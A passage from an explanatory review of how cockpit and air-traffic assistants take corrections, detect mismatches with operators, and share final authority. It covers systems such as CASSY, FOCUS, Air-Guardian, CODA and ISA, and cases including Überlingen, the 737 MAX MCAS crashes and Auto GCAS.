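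Buttons cover only the reasons that designers thought of, whereas a crew could explain almost anything in a sentence. The pilots who tried COMBI asked for natural voice interaction, and language models now make it practical to build. However, these models may not be allowed in European cockpits. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) interprets the EU's AI Act as ruling them out for safety-critical systems, because they can make up plausible information.

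Work on drones is further along. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas et al., 2026) presents a prototype that takes spoken or written commands and has controlled both drones and ground robots live. One language-model agent breaks a command into smaller tasks. Another finds places such as "the eastern tree line" on a map, using conventional software for the geometry. A third prepares the movement orders, which the operator must preview and confirm before the drones move. The system also stores a short summary of each exchange, so after an order about drone 5, the operator can say "move it" and the software can work out that "it" means drone 5.

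These are commands rather than explanations of a disagreement, and the software uses the stored summaries to follow a conversation, not to re-estimate the operator's priorities. Even so, the preview is a good model for handling a spoken correction. If the crew say, "We can't use A tonight, the runway's blocked," the assistant could display "A unavailable until landing, priorities unchanged" and wait for confirmation. If it displayed "Passenger comfort raised", the crew would see that it had misunderstood. Without the preview, a language model could misinterpret a clear sentence and set the wrong weight, and the crew would see only that B had moved to the top, as they wanted.

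Merritt and colleagues also argue that operators need to intervene at several levels of detail. They draw on earlier design work with Danish and Spanish emergency services and with security staff at a power plant. These practitioners want drones that can work without constant attention, but they resist systems they cannot constrain or override. One person cannot steer every drone in a large fleet, so an operator may need to set the aim and limits for the whole mission and still be able to redirect a few drones or take control of one. This is a position paper, so it is better evidence of what practitioners ask for than of how well such controls work.

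The level of a correction also determines how widely the assistant should apply it. If a commander moves the search area to the north bank of a river, the change applies to every drone, but if an operator pulls one drone away from a rescue helicopter, the assistant should not steer the whole fleet away from that side of the valley. A simple control ("this drone", "this group", "all drones") would let the operator set the scope, so the assistant would not have to infer it.

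### For this flight or for every flight

Corrections also apply for different lengths of time. A blocked runway may matter for an hour, a passenger's chest pains until landing, and a captain's dislike of crosswinds for her whole career. The safest default is for every correction to expire at the end of the flight unless someone deliberately keeps it. If the assistant drops a preference that still applies, the crew have to repeat the correction, but if it keeps an outdated one, a later crew may get a poor ranking without knowing why.

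That later crew may never have met the crew that made the correction. Pilots share aircraft, and pooling their choices can produce a setting that suits few of them. If half of an airline's captains would use a w of 0.1 and half would use 0.5, the average is 0.3, which puts B first for everyone. Pooled corrections could also spread a bad habit across the fleet.

The wider the effect of a change, the more people should have to agree to it. One reasonable division of responsibility would be:

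| Change | How long it lasts | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact, limit or aim for tonight | Until landing | The crew |
| A pilot's own value of w, within a tested range | Until the pilot changes it | The pilot, after seeing how it alters some sample rankings |
| The airline's default value of w | Until the next review | Flight operations and safety staff, with pilots' representatives |
| The hard limits, the factors in the formula or the way it learns | Until the next approved version | The maker and the regulator |

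Pilots' representatives belong in the third row because the airline has a financial interest in the default. Without them, the airline could collect a year of corrections, keep only those that favour its timetable and present the result as what crews prefer. If a pilot has a personal setting, the screen should show whose value of w is in use so that the other pilot can understand the ranking.

The last row explains why makers often freeze an approved system, so that it stops learning once it enters service. Approval is based on tests of a particular version, and if the assistant changes itself after every flight, those tests no longer cover the version in use. An airline with 200 aircraft could end up with 200 slightly different assistants, and after an incident investigators would have to reconstruct what the one involved had learned before the incident. Freezing also keeps the assistant's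 behaviour stable, so crews can predict it more easily.

But a frozen assistant repeats a known mistake until the next version arrives, and the crews have to correct it every time. A maker can reduce that burden by having a range of settings approved instead of a single value. A range is easy to test for the diversion formula. B's cost minus A's is 15 − 60w, a straight line, so an airport that has the lower cost at both ends of a range also has it everywhere in between. If pilots may set w anywhere from 0.1 to 0.2, A always ranks above B. If they may go up to 0.5, the order changes at 0.25, and the testers must check that both orders are acceptable. Testing only the ends of a range isn't enough for a neural network, because its output can change unexpectedly between two tested settings.

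While the assistant is frozen, it can still record corrections and any reasons the crews gave. The maker can then set aside corrections made because a runway was blocked, estimate new weights from the remaining choices, and run the revised version on past diversions to see which rankings change. The changed rankings are also useful for training crews, because a captain who has used the old version for a year should learn in a simulator, rather than during a real diversion, that the assistant now ranks B first.

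## Noticing a mismatch while work is under way

An operator can correct a suggestion only if somebody notices that it needs correcting. Often nobody does, because each action in a series can look normal even when the assistant's and operator's goals differ.

### One turn, four explanations

Suppose the crew have accepted airport A and the autopilot is flying the assistant's route when the captain turns the aircraft 20 degrees left. There are at least four possible reasons for the turn, and the software records it the same way in each case.

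| Cause | Why she turned | What the crew notice | A similar case at a control desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different aims | She wants more room around a storm, while the assistant gives more weight to flying time | The assistant keeps proposing the old route, although its facts are right | A tool keeps proposing the shortest path to a controller who wants to give fewer instructions |
| Different pictures of the situation | Her radar shows a storm cell that is missing from the assistant's data | The old route makes sense only if the cell is not there | The software predicts a climb that the pilot has just refused over the radio |
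| Different expectations of the machine | She is avoiding the storm and expects the autopilot to rejoin the route afterwards, but it will hold the new heading | Nothing, until the aircraft flies past the point where it should have turned back | The software changes the landing order because the controller did not touch the screen for a few seconds |
| Operator error | She meant to turn right | The assistant seems to be wrong | A controller turns the wrong one of two aircraft with similar call signs, and takes the alert for a false one |

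An operator's own mistake feels to her much like a fault in the assistant, because in both cases the assistant's output conflicts with what she is sure is right. Comparing facts before aims therefore makes sense. A flight crew, for example, can check in seconds whether the assistant has the right heading, fuel figure and runway status. If the facts match but the conflict remains, the aims probably differ. An operator's wrong expectation of what the assistant will do is harder to catch early, because the two appear to agree until the assistant does something she did not foresee.

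### Comparing actions with a plan

One way to detect a mismatch is to work out what the crew should be doing and compare it with what they do. In the early 1990s, engineers at the University of the German Armed Forces in Munich and the aircraft maker Dornier built a cockpit assistant called CASSY on this principle. Wittig and Onken (1993), in *Inferring Pilot Intent and Error as a Basis for Electronic Crew Assistance*, gave the central idea in their title. CASSY worked roughly as follows:

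1. A planner kept an up-to-date flight plan.
2. A model of standard procedure derived from the plan what the crew should do next, with a tolerance for each value such as heading, speed or flap setting.
3. The software compared the crew's actions with the model's.
4. If the difference exceeded the tolerance, it checked whether the actions fitted a known intention, such as avoiding weather or breaking off an approach.
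5. If one fitted, it revised the plan. If none did, it treated the deviation as an error and told the crew.

If the captain turns left and the new course leads around a storm in CASSY's weather data, the software would treat the turn as a new intention and plan a route from there. If the sky ahead is clear and no other intention fits the turn, it would point out the deviation. Comparing the crew's actions with the expected ones can also catch something the crew forgot to do, such as lowering the landing gear, which a system that reacts only to inputs would miss.

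The software can misjudge whether the crew meant to depart from the plan. It may give them needless warnings about something they did on purpose. It may also treat a mistake as intentional and revise the plan to fit it, so the crew lose the warning they needed. Showing the crew its interpretation, as the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate did, would reduce this second risk. A captain who had meant to turn right would notice a line such as "Avoiding storm, rejoining route in 40 miles".

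The Munich group tested CASSY extensively in a flight simulator and then on a research aircraft of the German Aerospace Centre (DLR), according to *The Cognitive Cockpit Assistant Systems CASSY/CAMA*. A report from Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, compared such a device to a third pilot and considered the concept feasible, provided that reliable voice recognition and a data link with air traffic control became available. CASSY needed both because controllers change the plan by radio. If a controller tells the crew to turn left and the software does not receive the instruction, it will treat the turn as a deviation from the plan.

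*The Crew Assistant Military Aircraft CAMA* describes the group's military successor, which also interpreted the situation, diagnosed problems and planned. Related work used adaptive models of pilots, which could keep a pilot's harmless habits from counting as deviations. A later European project, A-PiMod, estimated pilots' intentions with a hidden Markov model, which calculates the intention most likely to explain a series of visible actions. The researchers trained the model on recordings of pilots in a simulator. AOPA, the American aircraft owners' association, reported that the project also drew on pilots' eye movements and gestures.

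All these methods depend on the plan and the list of intentions. CASSY could recognise only the intentions its designers had listed, so it would have treated a sensible but unlisted manoeuvre as an error. The methods also raise no alert when a crew follows a bad plan perfectly. If the assistant ranked B first because it gave cost too much weight, and the crew accepted B without thinking, their actions would match the plan until landing.

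### Silent changes and narrowed attention

CASSY judged the crew against a plan. Frédéric Dehais and Catherine Tessier, researchers in Toulouse, instead studied conflicts between crew and automation without presuming that either was right. They distinguished conflicts over goals, over resources that both need, and conflicts of knowledge, in which both pursue the same goal with different information.

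With their colleague Sergio Pizziol, they modelled such conflicts as Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move from one state to another when certain events occur. In simplified form, one part of the model tracks the autopilot's mode and another tracks the mode the crew believe it is in. If the autopilot changes mode by itself and the crew receive no signal they are likely to notice, the autopilot's token moves but the crew's does not. An analyst can find such sequences in advance, and software can check for them in flight.

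Dehais and other colleagues tested a similar idea in *"Automation Surprise" in Aviation* (2015). They tracked the eyes of 16 pilots in a moving simulator during a conflict with the autopilot, and found that the pilots searched the instruments excessively and inefficiently. The team then built a demonstrator that recognised silent mode changes and displayed a message explaining what the autopilot was doing. Seven people tried it in three conflicts, with encouraging results. Software can detect a mode change with near certainty because the autopilot's data record it, but it can only estimate whether the pilot knows about the change.

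A message helps only if the pilot takes it in. In earlier experiments with a system called Ghost, Dehais, Tessier and Laurent Chaudron studied pilots who kept trying to reach or land at an airport when the weather called for giving up. A pilot in this state can stare at one instrument and miss alarms elsewhere, so Ghost briefly replaced the information the pilot was concentrating on with a short message. A designer would need to be very sure that the pilot was fixated before blanking an instrument in a real cockpit.

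### Where a startled pilot looks

A pilot's gaze can reveal a problem before she touches any control. FOCUS, a prototype from the HAIKU project, uses gaze to help a lone pilot after a shock such as a lightning strike. In *FOCUS*, Duchevet, Vo and colleagues distinguish startle, a reflex set off by something abrupt and intense, from surprise, which comes from a gap between what a person expects and what she perceives. Surprise is therefore a direct sign of a mismatched expectation, although its cause may be the weather rather than the machine.

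FOCUS gives each flight parameter, such as speed or altitude, an awareness score. While the pilot looks elsewhere, the score falls at a rate that depends on how important the parameter is and how fast it is changing. When the score drops below a threshold, a coloured box appears around the instrument, followed by a more urgent one if the pilot still does not look. The box disappears once the pilot glances at the instrument. The software also prompts slow breathing by brightening and dimming the cockpit lights over a ten-second cycle.

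Five professional pilots tried FOCUS in an Airbus A320 simulator. All five flew a scenario in which lightning struck the aircraft on final approach and disconnected the autopilot, and three also flew one in which cargo broke loose after take-off. The lightning strike startled and surprised the pilots as intended, and they rated it 7.0 out of 10 for startle and 7.6 for surprise. They rated the awareness support 3.85 out of 5 for usefulness, and one said it had drawn his attention to a change of speed he had missed. But they were unsure whether the assistant limited the harm done by startle and surprise.

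An experimenter stood in for the software that would recognise a startled pilot, so the trial did not test that ability. It did expose a weakness in the gaze tracking, because some boxes around the heading and the localizer (the guide to the runway's centreline) stayed red even while pilots were looking at them. As more boxes appeared, pilots no longer knew where to look first. FOCUS had to match each gaze to a small area of a crowded screen. *Real time head-mounted eye tracking interactions* describes software from ENAC, the French civil aviation university, that does this using visual markers in the cockpit. If the match is slightly off, the assistant will treat an attentive pilot as inattentive.

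*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes a later version of FOCUS that replaced the experimenter with gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many simple decision rules to detect startle from signals such as breathing, heart rate and skin conductance. The software then compares where the pilot is looking with where the emergency procedure requires her to look, and highlights the next instrument if she has not already turned to it. The paper reports that FOCUS helped startled pilots regain awareness and control quickly in two sets of simulations, but gives no figures.

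A better eye tracker would still give some false alerts, because a pilot can notice movement out of the corner of her eye. She can also look straight at a number without taking it in. *Enhancing Pilot Situational Awareness with Eye Tracking* (2026) describes another system that cues pilots to objects they have overlooked. Its developers plan to reduce false alerts by modelling peripheral vision and refining the rule for how long a look must last to count.

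### Comparing two patterns of attention

Air-Guardian, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compares the pilot's gaze with the attention of a neural network that can fly the aircraft itself. Yin, Chahine and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention*, trained the network to imitate expert flying. A saliency map shows which parts of the image most affect the network's steering, and an eye tracker shows where the pilot is looking. The software reduces each to a single point, the weighted centre:

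centre = Σ(weight × position) / Σ(weight)

If the two centres are close together, the pilot flies. If they are further apart than a set threshold, the guardian takes over. (The equation printed for this rule has the inequality the wrong way round, but the text is clear.)

Six people flew a simulated aircraft through a canyon, ten times with the guardian and ten times without it. They crashed in 46% of flights without it and 23% of flights with it. In a second trial, six people flew a real drone towards a red camping chair. With the guardian, their average top speed fell from 1.56 to 1.10 and their greatest distance from the ideal path fell from 1.03 to 0.86. In some of the drone tests, the human attention map came from a network trained to imitate a pilot rather than from a person's eyes.

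These results do not show that comparing attention is a good way to choose when to intervene. The simulator participants had no training in the task, while the guardian had learned from two hours of expert flying. The guardian might have reduced crashes only because a better pilot was flying part of the time. The researchers could have tested this by adding a condition in which the guardian took over equally often but at random moments.

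The weighted centre can also mislead. Suppose a network gives equal weight to two obstacles, one at position 10 and the other at position 90. The centre is at 50, where there may be nothing to see. If a pilot looks at the first obstacle, her gaze is 40 units from the centre, even though the network treats that obstacle as important. This is less likely in Yin and colleagues' task because they chose a type of network whose map clearly highlights the next waypoint, but a busy cockpit usually has more than one thing worth looking at.

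Even a perfect measure of attention would not show whether the captain and the assistant share a goal. As the aircraft nears A, both might be attending to the runway, the captain because she has decided to break off the landing and the assistant because it plans to continue. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot guarantee safety if nothing checks the pilot's inputs while the two attention patterns match. A pilot looking at the right place could still steer the wrong way.

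People with the same goal may attend to different things. PsyPost's *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots* reports that a model used eye movements to identify, with 97% accuracy, which member of a two-person crew was flying and which was monitoring. Two pilots who want the same safe landing look in different places because they have different jobs. An assistant that required the monitoring pilot to look where the flying pilot looks would discourage her from doing her own job. An operator's gaze is better evidence of what she may have missed than of what she wants.

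### Knowing what the machine will do next

Operators also have to notice when the machine is not doing what they expect. Nadine Sarter and David Woods began studying this problem in airliners in the early 1990s. Mode confusion occurs when the operator believes a machine is in one mode while it is in another, so a familiar input has an unexpected effect.

An Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the crew had probably entered "33" to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. In the mode the autopilot was in, "33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, several times too steep. The mismatch was over the meaning of that number, not the destination or the need to descend.

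Sarter and Woods tested 20 airline pilots on a Boeing 737 simulator and found that many had gaps in their understanding of the automation, especially in unusual situations with little time. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), they argued that the problem grows as machines become able to change modes on their own. Pilots then have to track the machine's mode changes as well as their own.

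Displaying the mode does not ensure that operators notice or understand a change. Airliners show the mode in short abbreviations above the main flight instruments. In a 2007 study, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots watched speed and altitude far more than the mode display. They often failed to notice automatic mode changes, and sometimes looked at the new mode without working out its consequences.

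A diversion assistant could replace abbreviations with a plain statement of its current aim, its next action and what would make it change its plan: "Flying to A. Descent starts in 4 minutes. New ranking if the runway closes." It should draw attention only to changes the crew did not order, because crews will soon ignore a message that confirms every button press. The statement should also appear where pilots already look. In the FOCUS trial, all five pilots noticed an icon that appeared for half a second on the main screens. Four never looked at the assistant's page on a tablet beside them during the exercises, and the fifth stopped looking at it once the support began.

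Pilots using Air-Guardian also need to know whether they or the system is flying. MIT News' *AI copilot enhances human precision for safer aviation* mentions feedback that a simple indicator, such as a bar, might show more intuitively when the guardian takes control. Researchers are also working on fuller displays. In summer 2025, DLR had 19 commercial pilots try out a "teaming display" for a pilot and a digital assistant in a simulator (DLR, 2025).

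### Why most alerts would be false

Any detector, whether it relies on plans, gaze or heart rate, has to find a few real mismatches among many normal decisions. Suppose that 1% of an operator's decisions hide a real mismatch. A detector catches 90% of these, and raises a false alarm on 5% of the decisions that are fine. Over 1,000 decisions:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real mismatch | 9 | 1 | 10 |
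| No mismatch | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |

About 59 alerts appear, and only nine are real. Each alert therefore has roughly a 15% chance of being real, so an operator who ignores one will usually be right. The air traffic controllers in the Project Bluebird study had learned to dismiss alerts when at least half were spurious, and here more than five out of six would be spurious.

Catching the tenth mismatch would barely help, because it would raise the number of true alerts from nine to ten while the 50 false ones remained. For half of the alerts to be real, the designer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9%. A stricter threshold would lower the rate but also miss more real mismatches.

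Requiring two detectors to agree looks more promising, but how much it helps depends on whether their errors are related. If each has the same error rates and their errors are unrelated, about 8 true and 2.5 false alerts remain, so three quarters are real. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 25 false alerts remain and only a quarter of all alerts are real. Related errors are likely. For example, a captain who goes around a storm leaves the planned route and looks at the radar instead of the instruments, which could set off both a plan detector and a gaze detector.

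The designer can also switch the detector on only when mismatches are common. If 20% of decisions go wrong in the minutes after a lightning strike, the original detector would produce 180 true and 40 false alerts per 1,000 decisions, so 82% of alerts would be real. This is a good argument for limiting FOCUS to emergencies, if it can recognise one. *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (2025) reports that a classifier told startle from surprise with 85.7% accuracy, but only 74.9% when it also had to recognise a normal state. Nearly every minute of a real flight is normal, so the false alarm rate in that state matters far more than the overall accuracy.

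Continuous monitoring makes the problem worse because it gives the software more chances to be wrong. A system that checks a pilot's gaze once a second makes 7,200 checks in a two-hour flight. Even if only one check in a thousand produced a false alarm, the pilot would get about seven per flight.

How many false alerts an operator can tolerate depends on the consequences of each one. A small question mark beside the route takes only a glance to check, while a guardian system that takes over the controls could itself cause an accident. The designer therefore has to set the alert threshold together with the rules for who acts after an alert. A signal too unreliable to justify interrupting anyone may still be useful in a review of many shifts.

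### Support triggered by a controller's decisions

IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022), researchers at Delft University of Technology, describe in *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support for Air Traffic Control* how they tested software that evaluates air traffic controllers' decisions and intervenes after bad ones. They wanted to stop controllers from making their own work harder. Under pressure, a controller may solve one conflict between aircraft with a turn that creates another.

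After each instruction, the software counted the pairs of aircraft on course to come within five nautical miles of each other in the next five minutes. It also calculated four alternatives for the conflict: turning either aircraft left or right. If the controller's instruction increased the count by more than the best alternative would have, the software recorded a "self-complicating" decision. After one, two or three of these, depending on the test condition, it proposed solutions for 30 seconds. The controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject each one.

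Eighteen students and staff members took part, none of them professional controllers. The researchers dropped the data of two who performed much worse than the rest. Each participant handled the same 15 minutes of traffic four times, once without support and once at each of the three thresholds. The researchers rotated the map to disguise the repetition. At the most sensitive threshold, support was active 24% of the time.

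| Measure | Effect of more sensitive support | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| New conflicts created by the participant | Fewer | Yes |
| Heading changes given to aircraft | Fewer | Yes |
| Short-term conflict alerts | Fewer | Yes |
| Extra distance flown | Slightly less, but inconsistent | No |
| Overall workload | No clear change | No |
| Effort and frustration | Higher | No |
| Acceptance of the system | Slightly lower | No |

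The support therefore made traffic safer and reduced the number of instructions. It probably also increased frustration and lowered acceptance, but the sample was too small to confirm this. Participants still accepted about 85% of the proposals. The only loss of separation happened at the most sensitive setting, after a participant rejected the software's advice.

Participants often complained that the proposals interfered with their own plans. "Sometimes I had another plan in my head," one said. They had knowingly put two aircraft on conflicting courses to solve a more urgent problem, and intended to turn one of them again later. The software evaluated each instruction as if it were final, so it recorded the first step of a two-step plan as a bad decision. CASSY's designers had tried to separate errors from intentions for this reason, but the Delft system had no step for this.

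IJtsma and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with professionals, whose plans are probably more elaborate. They conclude that decision-level support will remain problematic unless software gets better at inferring intent. They suggest instead giving controllers a better picture of the traffic and leaving the decisions to them. SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, has tested a form of this at the Swiss provider Skyguide. Software guided controllers' attention to the most relevant parts of the screen, which helped them focus and reduced clutter.

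A more recent project, CODA, adapts support to the controller's predicted mental state. The Technical University of Madrid (UPM) reports improvements in workload, stress and fatigue in early trials. Such a prediction may show when a controller needs help, but it is not a reliable guide to whether the controller has read the traffic correctly or has a good plan.

The Delft software could also have prompted the controller to indicate their plan. When a turn creates a conflict four minutes away, the controller could press a button meaning "I will fix this later". The software would then stay silent unless the controller had still not made the second turn with, say, two minutes left, when it would display a reminder. The controller would need only one press, and the reminder would catch a forgotten plan.

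## Deciding who prevails when operator and assistant disagree

Final authority is the right to decide what an aircraft, hospital or control room will do next when a correction or reminder does not settle a disagreement between operator and assistant. Designers have to assign it before the assistant enters service, because an operator with seconds to act has no time to work out who has it.

### Four rules

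Most designs follow one of four rules, which differ mainly in what happens if the operator does nothing.

| Rule | If the operator does nothing | In the diversion | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator must approve | Nothing changes | The assistant loads the route to A after the crew press a button | A good suggestion takes effect too late |
| The operator may veto within a time limit | The machine acts when the time runs out | It loads the route after 15 seconds unless the crew stop it | The operator never saw the suggestion |
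| The machine acts and the operator can stop it | The machine carries on | It turns towards A, and the crew can disconnect it | The operator notices too late, or the machine starts again |
| The machine prevails in a defined emergency | The machine acts, then hands back control | It pulls the aircraft up before a mountain | The machine detects an emergency that does not exist |

The first three rules appear on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation, which *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* sets out. At the last step, the computer decides everything and ignores the human. The fourth rule allows something close to that, but only during the emergency.

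One assistant can follow different rules for different tasks. CODA, the air traffic assistant that adapts to a controller's predicted mental state, has three modes. In the first it only monitors and informs, in the second it needs the controller's approval, and in the third it takes over a task unless the controller vetoes it. In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) limit CODA to support tasks that the controller can see, interrupt and reverse, such as a routine change of transponder code. The limits depend on an action's purpose as well as its type. CODA may help with a speed change that smooths traffic flow, but not with one that keeps two aircraft apart.

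### When silence counts as consent

The control-tower prototype described earlier is HAIKU's Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), a neural network built to sequence arrivals and departures at single-runway airports. If an arriving aircraft is flying faster than expected, the gap planned for a departure may become too small. ISA then moves the arrival ahead of the departure and shows the new order on the controller's screen. If the controller does not respond within a short period, the change takes effect.

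The software records the controller's silence the same way whatever the reason for it. The controller might agree with the proposal, but they might also be talking to a pilot, looking out of the window or still reading it.

The more often the controller reads proposals in time to veto them, the stronger the evidence that a proposal is good when the controller stays silent. Suppose that 10 of every 100 proposals are bad, and that the controller vetoes every bad proposal they read and no good ones.

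| Proposals read in time | Vetoed | Carried out | Bad proposals carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 91 | 1 |
| 60% | 6 | 94 | 4 |
| 20% | 2 | 98 | 8 |

When the controller reads 90% of the proposals, only about 1% of the unvetoed changes are bad, so the absence of a veto is good evidence that a change is sound. When they read 20%, about 8% are bad, which is little better than having no controller at all. ISA is likely to be used when controllers are reading few of its proposals, because those in the trials said they would probably turn to it when their workload was high, which is when they have the least time to read.

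Requiring approval would stop all the bad changes in this example, but at 20% it would also delay 72 good ones. Delay can also be unsafe, because a screen that still shows the old order is misleading if the faster arrival has made that order unworkable. The consequences also depend on what happens when a change takes effect. If ISA only renumbers the aircraft on the screen, the controller still has to clear each one to land or take off, and has another chance to notice a mistake. If other software acts on the new order, the controller may lose that chance.

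A longer time limit helps, up to a point. Controllers who reviewed CODA said that its five-second veto window was "much too short", that 10 seconds would be better, and that 15 would be better still. They also wanted to be able to take a task back at any time until CODA had started it. Only two controllers attended that session, so these figures are a starting point for testing rather than a standard. Even a 15-second window could expire while a controller was busy with a 20-second radio call.

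Silence is therefore acceptable as permission for minor, easily reversed changes, but it is not consent in the ordinary sense. A designer could make silence more informative by pausing the countdown while the controller is transmitting, or by starting it only after they have touched the proposal. The system should also log timeouts separately from approvals, because otherwise an assistant whose proposals nobody has time to read would appear to have a very high acceptance rate.

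### Opposite orders at Überlingen

Three older systems show what can happen when a machine's commands conflict with a person's. All three are conventional automation that follows fixed rules and does not learn or estimate anyone's goals, but their disputes over authority are similar enough to those involving AI assistants to be useful to designers.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision is imminent. The two aircraft's computers coordinate, so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigators, and FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, by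 the American regulator, give this sequence:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller does not take in the message |
| 5 | The Tupolev's copilot says again that TCAS is calling for a climb |

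The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. When the Tupolev's copilot first pointed out the conflict, the commander answered that the controller "is guiding us down". The controller was working alone, moving between two screens, and did not know that TCAS had given instructions. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, but it was approaching from their left.

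Both crews followed the procedures they had learned. The Tupolev's flight manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool for avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional instrument. The Boeing operator's manual required pilots to follow TCAS. Both crews would have been safer following the same rule, whichever it was, than following different ones.

Obeying the controller was worse for the Tupolev's crew than following neither the controller nor TCAS would have been. Both aircraft began at 36,000 feet and collided at 34,890. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing's descent alone would have put roughly 1,000 feet between them. That gap might have been a little smaller, because TCAS told the Boeing's crew to descend faster as the Tupolev descended too.

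The BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever the controller says, unless doing so is too dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization gave TCAS precedence in its procedures in November 2003. Two airliners had already nearly collided in Japan in 2001 after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS. An abrupt manoeuvre to avoid the collision seriously injured nine people.

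Under this precedence rule, the pilots still control the aircraft and may refuse a TCAS instruction that would endanger them. The rule settles which of two sources they should believe when there is no time to compare them. TCAS is a good choice because it measures the other aircraft directly and coordinates with that aircraft's computer, while the controller's information may be several seconds old.

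AI assistants could create similar conflicts. Two crews diverting from the same storm might each have an assistant while one controller directs both aircraft. Even if each captain had final authority, neither would know from that what the other was about to do. Everyone involved has to follow the same rule for resolving such a conflict and know when someone else is acting on a machine's instruction. BFU also recommended sending TCAS instructions to controllers' screens automatically, so that controllers would not depend on a radio call from a busy crew.

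### An override that did not last: the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that controls the aircraft's pitch. A pilot could stop the movement by pressing the electric trim switch on the control column, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. In their 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash, Indonesia's accident investigators describe how the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer. The first officer made smaller corrections, and the aircraft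 dived into the sea.

Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. It expected a crew to recognise the stabiliser's movement as a known type of trim failure and respond within seconds. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had met the fault on the same aircraft. They survived after an extra pilot in the cockpit helped them identify the problem and they cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but by then they were flying too fast to turn the manual trim wheel. The motor later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

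The crews had final authority throughout, in the sense that no rule required them to accept what MCAS did. But they had to keep overriding MCAS because it could activate again after each override. Boeing had limited how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation but not how many times it could activate, so the total movement could keep growing.

The Federal Aviation Administration required changes before American airlines could fly the aircraft again in late 2020. The new software compares readings from two sensors and shuts MCAS off if they disagree. MCAS now acts only once per event, and never so strongly that the pilot cannot counter it by pulling back on the control column.

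An assistant that only makes suggestions can wear down its operator in a similar way. Suppose the captain rejects B, but the assistant puts it back at the top of the list every time the wind data refresh. After the sixth rejection, she may accept B just to clear the screen. Her rejection should stand until something relevant changes. When the assistant suggests B again, it should say what has changed, for example "B suggested again: crosswind down from 28 to 12 knots."

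### Waiting until the last moment: Auto GCAS

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control from the pilot to stop a fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. These crashes often happen when a pilot is disoriented, concentrating on a target or unconscious from the force of a turn. Crashes into the ground account for 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024).

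The software continually calculates the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a map of the terrain. It acts only when the aircraft is about to run out of room for the manoeuvre. Its designers ranked their requirements in this order:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

The system's purpose comes last because fighter pilots often fly low and fast deliberately, and a system that pulled up too early would ruin missions and might cause an accident. Pilots would probably switch it off and lose its protection. The FAA VAIL project's *GCAS introduction* explains that the system does nothing unless it is sure that the danger is real and that it is making things safer. Pilots can also override it, according to Defence Blog.

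The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, probably because the two counts were made at different times. The FAA VAIL project reports no F-16 ground collisions in more than eight years after installation. Counting a "save" requires judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, but some cases leave little doubt, such as that of a trainee in Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* who lost consciousness in flight and survived.

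Auto GCAS works as an exception to human authority because it handles a narrow situation. No pilot wants to hit the ground, so the system does not have to estimate anyone's priorities. It can measure the danger and remove it with one simple manoeuvre. It also avoids most real disagreements by waiting until a competent pilot would already have acted. A pilot who has done nothing by then has almost certainly not seen the danger or cannot respond.

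Choosing between airports A and B meets none of these conditions. Both are safe, the choice depends on priorities, and the crew have minutes to discuss it. The success of Auto GCAS therefore does not support letting an assistant overrule a captain about where to land.

Even a well-defined emergency function may be hard to bring to airliners. NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, notes that engineers see no reason similar technology could not work there, but that pilots insist on final authority. A system that acts only after the pilot's last chance to act takes away very little of that authority. It is harder to show that the system would almost never act by mistake during an ordinary approach to an airport surrounded by mountains.

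### Why an uncertain machine should defer

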